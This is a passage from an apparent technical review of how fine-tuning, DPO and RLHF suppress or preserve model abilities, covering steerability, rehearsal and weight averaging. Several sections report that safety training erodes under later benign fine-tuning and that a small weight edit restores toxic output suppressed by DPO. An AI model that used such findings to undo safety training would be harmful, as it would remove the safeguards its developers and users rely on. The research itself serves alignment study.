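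They trained one copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, for 12 runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They held out all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

At each stage they measured the model's default behavior, steerability and recognition. To test the default, they asked the model a question with no hint of which side to take. To test steerability, they described one side as a principle in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. To test recognition, they gave the same description and asked which of the two answers expressed it. A question counted as steerable or recognized only if the model got it right for both sides.

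Under SFT, all three models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly every unseen question. Llama could initially follow both sides on 88% of questions, but this fell to 27% after 48 updates and 0.9% by the end of training. The drop was almost the same on work and family questions, so the model had learned to favour a value across topics.

These figures exaggerate the loss because training used only multiple-choice questions. Dierking and colleagues also collected free-form answers, which another model rated from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balanced and 7 meaning full agreement with the requested side. When Llama was prompted to take the side it had been trained against, its average rating fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after. It could still argue for a side it almost never picked in multiple-choice questions, though less firmly than before.

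The DPO runs give the clearest evidence that a model can adopt a one-sided default without losing its other views. The trained side became the default at every strength of KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 2, GPT-4.1 mini could still follow both sides on more than 80% of questions. With a weight of 0.05, within the range Slocum and colleagues describe as typical, it could do so on fewer than 25%.

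The results for RLHF were less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell throughout training, and fell faster when the penalty was weaker. In written answers, the loss depended on how long training lasted, and some runs with stronger penalties ended up the least steerable. The multiple-choice figures are also less reliable here, because the final models put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters. Disagreement among raters did little to protect the default. At the weakest penalty, the model chose the trained side 92% of the time when all the preference labels favoured it, 93% when three quarters did, and 70% when 55% did.

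### Whether the model cannot or will not

A model may fail to take the requested side because it can't tell which answer that side calls for, or because it can tell and doesn't comply. The recognition test should distinguish the two. If a model passes the test but still gives the wrong answer when steered, the failure looks like refusal. Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures came with recognition failures, and only a small share looked like refusal.

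They then trained the final Llama models only on recognition questions, with the correct answers for both sides. This training included no instructions to adopt a view, but steerability recovered after a few updates. They ran the same sequence on Pew Research Center survey questions on which two groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, mostly disagree. The table gives percentages of unseen questions.

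| Questions | Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday decisions | Steerability | 88 | 1 | 95 |
| Everyday decisions | Recognition | 76 | 11 | 94 |
| Politics | Steerability | 46 | 31 | 66 |
| Politics | Recognition | 13 | 33 | 64 |
| Religion | Steerability | 42 | 32 | 78 |
| Religion | Recognition | 14 | 19 | 78 |

The trained side remained the default on about 90% of questions in all three sets, although in one of the 12 everyday-decision runs it dropped to 35%. (The religion test had only 50 unseen questions.)

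Low recognition probably doesn't mean the model can't tell the answers apart. By the end of SFT, Llama chose the trained side's answer on at least 99% of unseen everyday questions, which it could hardly have done without distinguishing the two. A model that ignores the description and always picks its preferred answer scores zero on the recognition test, because it is wrong whenever the description fits the other side. The 11% score could therefore reflect the same habit that made steering fail. The survey results also suggest that steering doesn't require recognition. Before training, the model could follow both sides on 46% of the political questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%. One-sided training then raised recognition while steerability fell.

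### Hidden or taught again

Several details suggest that recognition training uncovered an ability the model still had. The training worked quickly, and it worked on questions about work and family, which the model had never practised. It was entirely multiple-choice, yet compliance in written answers rose to 6.63, above its starting level of 6.28. Written answers had also kept leaning towards the requested side, so the model had evidently retained much of the ability.

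But recognition training also taught the model something. Steerability ended above its starting level on all three sets of questions, and on religion it nearly doubled. Uncovering an old ability wouldn't raise it past where it started. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other. They also didn't give the original model the same recognition training, which would have shown how much of the gain came from teaching. Most plausibly, the model still had most of the steerability it seemed to lose on everyday decisions, and the gains beyond the starting level were new.

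Steerability is also hard to measure in the recovered models, because seven of the 12 put less than a fifth of their probability on the two answer letters. The other five put at least half there and had an average steerability of 95%, so scoring alone doesn't explain the recovery. In some runs, however, many of the written answers were malformed.

Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the training objective, so that the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear. If ordinary RLHF would express perspective $s$ with probability $p(s)$ and the target is $q(s)$, the new optimum is

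$$p^*(s)\propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the added penalty. If RLHF would give one view 99% of the time, the target is an even split and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the model gives that view 91% of the time. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of different answers stay as RLHF would have set them. In two small trials, a practical version of the method moved the mix of views closer to the target. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether it also preserves steerability.

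### Released models and in-context steerability

Released assistants go through much more varied training than these one-sided runs. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that require adapting to new information in the prompt. A typical task gives a survey respondent's earlier answers and asks for the next one. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On eight ordinary ability tests with solved examples in the prompt, it was better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. Tuned models could still use examples to work out the task, but they were worse at using them to predict a particular person's answers.

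Part of this is the overconfidence seen in calibration tests. When predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after tuning, but the model gave little probability to answers other than its first choice. Its average loss therefore rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of the person's actual answer from about 22% to under 2%.

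Sorensen and colleagues also trained models on a large collection of tasks with many valid answers, using next-token loss on the outputs. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, accuracy matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, exceeded it in 3 and fell short in 2. They started from base models, so these results show that fine-tuning can leave steerability intact, but not that the method would restore it in a finished assistant.

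### What DPO leaves inside the network

The same persistence is a problem when the behaviour is unwanted. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an early account of how DPO affects toxic language, using GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They trained a probe to tell toxic comments from ordinary ones, then looked for weights that pushed the model's output in the toxic direction. They found vectors in the feed-forward layers that promoted insults and obscenities.

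DPO on about 24,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text cut the model's average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the model's internal state so that it activated those vectors less. When the researchers made a small edit to the tuned model's weights, the score rose to 0.458 and the model's predictions of ordinary text got no worse. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and suggested that the KL penalty might explain why the changes were so small and widespread.

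Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explanation was incomplete. In GPT-2 medium and three larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, they set only the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their levels after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Roughly half of those neurons moved the model towards toxicity, so the net reduction was the difference between two large, opposing totals.

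Yang and colleagues dispute where the change happens, but they also found that the weights hardly moved. Small weight changes alone are weak evidence that an ability survives. In Lee and colleagues' model, every set of weights stayed almost parallel to its original direction, including those responsible for the politer behaviour. If changes that small can teach a model to avoid toxic text, they might also damage an ability. The edit that restored toxicity is much better evidence because it worked without training on toxic examples. But it comes from one small, old model, and producing swear words is much simpler than carrying out a complicated harmful task.

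### The claim that models revert to pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make a broader claim. They argue that language models are elastic, and that further fine-tuning of almost any kind tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses several datasets at once. When new data disturb it, the fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

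$$|\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\mathrm{pre}}\approx|\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{align}}|\,\Delta_{\mathrm{align}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in KL divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data should change a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. But the derivation assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model no longer trains on the pretraining text, so it's unclear how far the result applies.

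Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but their positivity fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Training on safe and unsafe answers produced a similar pattern. But negative reviews directly train a model away from positive writing, so a rapid drop doesn't show that the model is returning to its pretrained behavior.

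Training on unrelated data is a fairer test, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) includes it. The researchers trained base models on safe answers and then on general instructions unrelated to safety. Safety still declined, and among models that had reached the same level of safety, it declined faster in those trained on narrower data. Conversely, models first trained to misbehave returned to their earlier level of safety after a few steps on harmless data.

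Their explanation doesn't need a special pull from pretraining. Each SFT step raises the probability of the training examples and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently says. In the simplest case, the second part changes the chance $S$ of a wanted answer in proportion to

$$-S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_j b_j^2$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the probabilities of individual answers within the wanted and unwanted groups. Each sum is the chance that two answers from the same group match, so it is large when the model keeps repeating itself. Suppose 90% of answers are wanted and the unwanted ones have a sum of 0.1. If the wanted answers are repetitive, with a sum of 0.5, the expression is −0.44. If they are as varied as the unwanted ones, it is only −0.08. This would explain why safety training on a few stock refusals wears off quickly. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure these quantities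 in full-sized models, so their experiments test only the theory's broad predictions, and only for SFT.

Pretraining still affects a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems, then asked them what an AI assistant would do in various high-stakes situations. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and a model pretrained with about 1% extra documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. After both models had gone through the same SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%. But the results don't all fit a simple pull towards pretraining. A third model, pretrained with extra documents about misbehaving AI, started at 51%, yet after the same tuning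 it chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did.

### What should rehearsal preserve?

If old behaviour is still recoverable after tuning, rehearsal on old data may help bring it back. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning might make undesirable behaviour more likely if the data contained it, and the smallest InstructGPT model did lose its gains in truthfulness. They suggested filtering toxic content out of the pretraining data or adding synthetic instructions to it.

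Filtering has a drawback, because a model must be able to recognise insults to moderate a forum. Training on examples of unwanted behaviour may even make that behaviour easier to control. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports an experiment that added text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive message board, to otherwise clean pretraining data. The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text grew, but they produced less toxic text once the researchers steered them away from toxicity. Probes also identified toxicity more accurately inside these models. A clearer internal representation of toxicity may let later training target it more precisely.

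Developers have to decide whether they want to remove the knowledge or only the tendency to use it. For rude language, changing the tendency is probably enough, and rehearsal on text that discusses or labels abuse could keep the knowledge without rewarding the model for being abusive. For a dangerous skill, a developer may want to remove the knowledge too, and rehearsing any old text that teaches the skill makes that harder.

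Later fine-tuning can also erode safety training, and rehearsal can help protect it. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned four assistants on harmless tasks such as school mathematics and medical questions, and found that they gave more harmful answers as training went on. They then had each model generate its own safety examples and made these 10% of the training mix. Averaged over five tasks, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time without rehearsal and 0.6% with it. For Mistral 7B, the rate was 45.5% without rehearsal and 13.7% with it, though its accuracy on two of the tasks dropped by four and nine points.

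The models answered some of their own safety prompts badly, so Fang and colleagues used a separate safety model to find those answers and revised them before training. The method was therefore not pure rehearsal, which would have trained the models on their faults as well as their good behaviour. The choice of data also mattered, since replacing the self-generated examples with one public safety dataset raised Llama's share of harmful answers to 31.6%.

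### How to tell whether a behaviour is gone

A model that no longer shows a behaviour may still relearn it unusually fast. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed the training until all of them were back near the original level, and then trained them towards the behaviour again. Models with more initial training relearned it faster, even though all the models' outputs had looked much the same before retraining. This held for safety, broad misbehaviour, and positive and negative film reviews. By this test, the behaviour was not erased, but the models had both learned and lost it through SFT, so the result may not hold for behaviours learned in pretraining and lost through preference training.

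For legitimate alternatives, a better version of Dierking and colleagues' experiment would give both the one-sided model and the original model recognition training on five of the six value dimensions, then test steerability on the sixth. The original model's results would show how much the training itself teaches. If the one-sided model caught up with the original on the sixth dimension, the ability had been hidden. If it recovered only on the dimensions it had practised, the training was probably teaching the ability again.

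Researchers could test whether DPO erases an unwanted behaviour by using a harmless stand-in, such as a habit of writing in rhyme. They would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text without rhymes, then use DPO to discourage rhyming in both. If the ordinary model then relearned to rhyme no faster than the other, and neither other prompts nor probes could find the ability, DPO would have erased it. To test whether filtering the rhymes out of rehearsed text is enough to stop rehearsal from preserving the habit, they would run DPO on two more copies of the ordinary model, one rehearsing old text with the rhymes and one rehearsing it without them.

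## Does rehearsal protect abilities it does not rehearse?

A developer can rehearse only a sample of what a model has learned. A modest sample may be enough if rehearsal also protects abilities outside it. If it doesn't, good scores on benchmarks similar to the sample will hide losses elsewhere. Experiments so far show that the protection extends to closely related tasks, but nobody has properly tested how far it extends.

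### Rehearsal against weight averaging

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared rehearsal with other remedies during preference training. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, partly because its pretraining data was public. After SFT on chatbot conversations that users had shared, they tuned the model for helpfulness and harmlessness by rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores for French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

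Early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights or outputs, and LoRA all reduced the loss of abilities, but they also lowered reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than nearly all the other methods. In separate runs with PPO, averaging also did better than a stronger KL penalty.

Rehearsal mixed random samples of pretraining text into the tuning data, in amounts from a quarter to four times the size of the tuning data. It beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. At the largest setting, pretraining text made up 80% of the training tokens, so a shortage of rehearsal can't easily explain the result. Still, the experiment covered only one model, with 3 billion parameters, and one form of rehearsal, plain next-token training.

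### How much a sample covers

The tuning data came to 400 million tokens, so the largest rehearsal sample was 1.6 billion tokens out of 1.2 trillion, or 0.13% of the pretraining data. (Lin and colleagues give 0.03% in one place and about 0.01% in another, but 0.03% is the share for 400 million tokens.)

Suppose the average document has 1,000 tokens and some ability appears in one document per million. Pretraining then included about 1,200 documents that used the ability, while the rehearsal sample would include 1.6 on average. For a random sample of $N$ documents and an ability with frequency $f$, the chance of missing the ability altogether is about

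$$P(\text{none})\approx e^{-Nf}$$

With $Nf=1.6$, that is 20%. For a sample the size of the tuning data alone, it is 67%.

A larger random sample makes it more likely that the ability appears at least once, but it doesn't increase the ability's share of the rehearsal loss, which stays at about one millionth. If preference training strongly suppresses a rare ability, direct rehearsal will do little to counteract it. Whether the ability survives then depends on how much it overlaps with more common material.

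Lin and colleagues suggest that rehearsal did worse than averaging on two of the three kinds of test because the rehearsal data covered too little of the relevant material. This is plausible for translation but less so for common sense, because web text is full of everyday situations. The baseline may also have favoured averaging. They measured lost ability relative to the model after SFT, and averaging moves the weights back towards that model, whereas rehearsal pulls the model towards raw pretraining text.

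### Why averaging may help

Averaging uses no old data, so it can't favour the abilities that a sample happens to contain. Lin and colleagues explain its success with a simplified classifier. Two models each rely on $n$ weak clues, any of which may fail, and they share $n_o$ of them. In the averaged model, a shared clue keeps its full weight and any other clue gets half. If both models' clues are relevant to the task, the ratio of signal to noise grows by a factor of

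$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}$$

This is 1.41 if the models share no clues and 1 if they share all of them. Averaging helps because two different sets of clues are less likely to fail together. It doesn't help if the tasks are so different that one model's clues have no bearing on the other's task.

Lin and colleagues reasoned that the early layers of a language model handle information most tasks need, such as word meanings, so averaging should help most there. They split the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the early layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores above those of the tuned model. This result fits the theory, but the theory describes a classifier with independent clues, which is much simpler than a language model.

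They then gave each group $k$ its own ratio:

$$\theta^{[k]}_{\mathrm{avg}}=\alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]}_{\mathrm{after}}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta^{[k]}_{\mathrm{before}}$$

The method fixes the mean of the ratios, which is meant to keep overall forgetting roughly steady. It then chooses the ratios that give the highest probability to about 2,000 high-reward answers from the tuned model. Three groups worked better than a single ratio, and six or nine worked slightly worse than three, probably because of overfitting. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model tuned with DPO, the method raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and later results for averaging have been mixed. Hu and colleagues found that it restored calibration, but Harmon and colleagues found it unreliable for accuracy.

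### Withholding tasks from rehearsal

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) kept some tasks out of the rehearsal data to test directly whether protection spreads to them. Using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, they rehearsed up to four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). They withheld four others: ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande (working out which of two things a sentence refers to), PIQA (everyday physical common sense) and SVAMP (short arithmetic problems). No examples, descriptions or scores from the withheld tasks influenced the choice of what to rehearse.

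The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model before and after SFT on C-STANCE, where the task is to judge the stance of Chinese texts. The figures after training are averages over five runs.

| Task | Before | No rehearsal | One task rehearsed | Four tasks, stored answers | Four tasks, self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE (new) | 52.4 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| MMLU (in the set of four) | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
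| HellaSwag (in the set of four) | 73.9 | 67.3 | 69.0 | 74.3 | 73.5 |
| BoolQ (in the set of four) | 85.1 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (withheld) | 87.7 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| WinoGrande (withheld) | 60.9 | 55.4 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| PIQA (withheld) | 83.6 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| SVAMP (withheld) | 32.0 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.5 | 35.1 |

Rehearsing one task hardly helped, but rehearsing four brought all the withheld tasks back to their starting level or slightly above, without hurting performance on the new task.

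Protection was less complete when the models trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without rehearsal, average accuracy on the withheld tasks fell by 6.0, 4.4 and 3.5 points from the smallest model to the largest. Stored rehearsal prevented about two thirds of this, leaving losses of 1.3 to 2.0 points. When the models instead rehearsed questions and answers that the original model had generated, average accuracy rose slightly at all three sizes, though at least one withheld task still got worse each time. Cho and colleagues didn't test why self-generated material did better. A model's own answers may require fewer changes to its weights than answers from an outside dataset.

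In a smaller experiment, the same researchers trained the largest model on 256 examples and counted how many of its originally correct answers became wrong. Stored rehearsal reduced these losses by nearly as much on the withheld tasks (33%, from 5.7% of those answers to 3.8%) as on the rehearsed tasks (39%, from 3.7% to 2.3%). The model still lost more answers on the withheld tasks, but it also did so without rehearsal, so this gap does not show that rehearsal mainly protected the tasks it covered. Each method had only two runs. Rehearsal also replaced 59 of the 256 medical examples, so some of the apparent protection may come from learning less medicine.

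These results are good evidence that rehearsal can protect abilities it does not rehearse, but the withheld tasks closely resembled rehearsed ones. SVAMP and GSM8K both consist of arithmetic word problems, and ARC-Challenge and MMLU both include multiple-choice science questions. Rehearsal may also have only kept the models answering in the expected format, in which case the underlying abilities would not have eroded even without it. The experiments provide little evidence about abilities unlike any in the rehearsal set, such as writing poetry or following an unusual persona.

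Rehearsing a wider range of tasks seemed to protect more. When Cho and colleagues split the four rehearsed tasks into two pairs, rehearsing all four preserved 3.0 to 4.4 points more of the originally correct answers on withheld tasks than rehearsing the better pair. A developer still has to list tasks to rehearse, but the largest model could help choose from a list. When told what the new task was, it picked two tasks that protected the withheld ones almost as well as all four did. The smaller models chose no better than chance. In a single pilot run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model proposed additional tasks, and accuracy then fell on the new task and on all four withheld tasks. The pilot had no comparison run, so it doesn't show whether the proposals did any harm.

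### Measuring on the rehearsed text

Rehearsal can produce a misleading gain if researchers measure forgetting on the same kind of text that the model rehearsed. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained new facts into models that store each weight in four bits. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B rehearsed text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and was tested on other articles from the same collection. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) improved from 11.71 to 10.31 while it learned about a quarter of the new facts, so it seemed to have forgotten nothing.

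But every method tested worsened perplexity on LAMBADA, an unrehearsed test of predicting the last word of a passage. In the worst case, training on 10,000 facts raised LAMBADA perplexity from 28.7 to 129.7. WikiText perplexity fell slightly, from 11.73 to 11.69, so measuring it alone would have missed the damage.

Liu and colleagues then changed only the source of the rehearsed text. The Pile and C4 are large, broad collections of text. LAMBADA perplexity was about 29 before training.

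| Rehearsed text | New facts recalled (%) | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 94.7 | 11.85 | 46.0 |
| The Pile | 95.3 | 13.64 | 35.2 |
| C4 | 94.7 | 13.26 | 35.3 |
| All three | 95.4 | 12.16 | 35.4 |

Rehearsing WikiText gave the best score on WikiText and the worst on LAMBADA. About 60% of the damage on LAMBADA came from rehearsing only WikiText instead of a mixture of sources. Even with the broader sources, LAMBADA perplexity was still more than 20% above its starting level.

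Another experiment trained a model on six batches of invented facts in turn. Rehearsing the earlier batches raised the share of first-batch recall retained at the end from 19% to 85%. It did not improve general prediction, as final LAMBADA perplexity was 50.0 without rehearsal and 50.7 with it. Reusing the same rehearsal text on every pass made the model memorise that text and do much worse on other text from the same source. Drawing new samples for each pass avoided this.

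The experiments used a small model with an unusual constraint on its weights, and some ran only once. They also trained the model on facts rather than preferences. The measurement problem doesn't depend on these limitations, though. InstructGPT's developers partly avoided it by rehearsing pretraining text and testing the model on benchmarks that differed in form from that text.

### When loss and ability disagree

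Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide larger-scale evidence in *Replay on Demand*. They continued pretraining Nemotron and Qwen models on German or legal text, using about 12 billion tokens per run. For Nemotron, they could rehearse text from the model's own pretraining data. Qwen's pretraining data isn't public, so they used Nemotron's instead.

Their method chooses what to rehearse during training. It scores each piece of old text by how much its loss has risen since the start, and each piece of new text by how much the model still has to learn from it:

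$$\rho_{\mathrm{old}}(x)=\ell_{\theta}(x)-\ell_{\theta_0}(x),\qquad \rho_{\mathrm{new}}(x)=\ell_{\theta}(x)-\ell_{\mathrm{specialist}}(x)$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the current model's loss, $\ell_{\theta_0}$ is the starting model's loss, and the specialist is a model already trained on the new text alone. At each step, the method draws twice as many pieces as it needs and trains on the highest-scoring half. It therefore rehearses little at first and more as the model starts to forget, and it concentrates on the kinds of text the model is forgetting fastest.

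The researchers measured forgetting as the rise in loss on general text and as the average drop in accuracy across four groups of benchmarks. The table shows some of the German results.

| Model | Method | Loss on German | Rise in loss on general text | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | No rehearsal | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 17% old text | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
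| Qwen3.5 9B | 65% old text | 1.867 | 0.007 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Replay on Demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Weight averaging, 60% adapted model | 1.853 | 0.188 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron 12B | No rehearsal | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| Nemotron 12B | 32% old text | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 12B | Replay on Demand | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |
| Nemotron 12B | Weight averaging, 80% adapted model | 1.815 | 0.289 | 5.2 |

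With 17% old text, Qwen's loss on general text rose a twelfth as much as without rehearsal, but its accuracy still fell about half as much. Replay on Demand did slightly better than this fixed mixture on loss and slightly worse on accuracy. Its shortfall was mainly in reasoning and mathematics, where accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with about 10 without rehearsal and less than 6 with fixed mixtures.

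Thede and colleagues explain how substitute text can produce this mismatch. If the weights move by a small amount $\Delta$, the average change in loss on rehearsal text $q$ is roughly

$$g_q^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H_q\,\Delta$$

where $g_q$ is the gradient at the start and $H_q$ describes how the loss curves. A model has already learned its own pretraining data about as well as it can, so $g_q$ is close to zero there and most changes to the weights raise the loss. Substitute text is less familiar, so $g_q$ is not zero. The model can then lower the loss by learning the style and content of the substitute, and this gain can offset damage to what it knew before. They suggest that a KL divergence from the starting model would avoid the problem, because any departure from the starting model would count against it. They didn't test this, but it agrees with Marek and colleagues' finding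 that another developer's data helped with a KL penalty and did harm with next-token training.

Substitute data probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because Nemotron's rehearsal used its own pretraining data and the results show a similar one. For Nemotron, weight averaging and the mixture with 32% old text produced about equal gains in German and about equal drops in accuracy, but averaging raised the loss on general text almost four times as much. For Qwen, averaging raised this loss 27 times as much as the mixture with 65% old text did, yet accuracy fell less with averaging. Rehearsal trains directly on the kind of text that the loss measures, so a comparison based on that loss favours rehearsal. The benchmarks could be biased towards averaging, because they consist entirely of multiple-choice questions and averaging may have damaged the models' writing in ways that such questions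 don't detect.

Thede and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the gap between 5.2 and 6.1 points could easily be chance. The fourfold and 27-fold differences are much harder to attribute to chance. They are a reason not to treat low loss on old text as proof that abilities survived preference training.

### Combining the stages of training

Another approach is to avoid separate stages, so that no dataset becomes old. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that training on SFT data and preference data one after the other leaves a model worse at the combination than it needs to be. For example, suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, and the two losses are $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$. Training on the first and then the second ends at $\theta=1$, with an average loss of 0.5. Training on both together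 ends at $\theta=0.5$, with an average loss of 0.25. Training longer in each stage doesn't close the gap.

They prove that for some datasets a gap of this kind remains no matter how long each stage lasts. In their proof, DPO comes before SFT, as when somebody fine-tunes a finished assistant. Assistants are usually built in the opposite order. They argue that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the two datasets contain different prompts.

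Adding the two losses at every step would take a lot of memory, so the simplest method from Fernando and colleagues chooses between them at random. Each step trains on preference pairs with probability $\lambda$ and on SFT examples otherwise, which on average optimises the same weighted combination. With Llama 3 8B, they report gains over training in sequence of up to 3% on MMLU and up to 31% in win rate. MMLU wasn't one of the two objectives, so its small gain may be a sign of wider protection, but these are best-case figures. Joint training doesn't directly protect an ability that neither dataset uses.

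Developers can also mix some of the data from a later training stage into an earlier one. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text, trained them on a second subject such as music, and then fine-tuned them on a third, such as chemistry. In some runs, they mixed some or all of the music text into pretraining. This made almost no difference to the models' loss on music text right after the music training, but models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music after the chemistry training.

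Early exposure to music text improved retention even when the total amount of that text was fixed. Models that saw some of it during pretraining did slightly worse on music at first but retained more after the chemistry training. Feng and colleagues suggest that early exposure lets a model store the material in more specialised features, which later training disturbs less. They tested models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, measured only loss, and used no preference data. Even so, the result matters for judging repairs, because two models can have the same score after tuning and still differ in how well the ability survives the next round of training.

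### What developers report

Developers already use such methods in large models, but they publish little evidence of what the methods achieve. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes adding a pretraining-style loss on selected high-quality examples during reinforcement learning, to keep the model from forgetting that material and from overfitting to the reinforcement learning tasks. This loss resembles the $\gamma$ term in InstructGPT, but OpenAI drew its text from the general pretraining data, whereas a hand-picked set covers only what its curators thought to include.

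DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3.2, also from 2025, describes training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning, partly to avoid the forgetting that comes with separate stages. This rehearses every task in the mixture but nothing outside it.

Neither company published a comparison with a model trained without the measure, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped or whether it protected anything beyond the chosen data. OpenAI did publish such a comparison for InstructGPT in 2022.

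### A test for unrehearsed abilities

A better experiment would swap the rehearsed and withheld abilities, so that a difference in fragility isn't mistaken for a difference in protection. Researchers could choose two groups of abilities with little in common, such as translation and poetry in group $X$ and arithmetic and chemistry in group $Y$. Starting from the same SFT model, they would run the same preference training without rehearsal, with rehearsal of $X$ and with rehearsal of $Y$. A fourth run would rehearse broad web text, and weight averaging would provide a comparison that needs no old data. They would need to remove examples of the withheld group from each rehearsal set. They should also add rehearsal data to the preference data rather than replace part of it, and compare models with the same average reward.

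Let $F_X(r)$ be the share of originally correct answers in group $X$ that become wrong when the researchers rehearse $r$. The spread of protection to $X$ is then

$$T_X=\frac{F_X(\text{none})-F_X(Y)}{F_X(\text{none})-F_X(X)}$$

A $T_X$ of 1 means rehearsing $Y$ protected $X$ as well as rehearsing $X$ did. A value of 0 means it gave no protection, and a negative value means it made the loss worse. If the model loses 10% of its correct answers without rehearsal, 4% when $X$ is in the rehearsal set and 8% when only $Y$ is, then $T_X$ is one third. The ratio is meaningful only if rehearsing $X$ clearly helps $X$.

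The differences may be small, so detecting them requires large tests. If a model loses 5% of its correct answers, a test with 512 questions it originally answered correctly measures that loss with a standard error of about one percentage point. About 2,000 such questions would halve that error. Researchers should also run the unchanged model twice to see how many answers change by chance, and repeat each training run several times.

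Researchers should also count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. In Cho and colleagues' pilot, accuracy on SVAMP fell from 78% to 20%, and the number of responses with no readable final answer rose from 92 to 303 out of 512. This increase could account for up to 41 percentage points of the drop in accuracy.

Researchers should also test calibration by fitting a temperature on the rehearsed subjects and applying it to the withheld ones. To test steerability, they could ask the models to write answers from points of view absent from the rehearsal text, and compare how fully each model adopts them.

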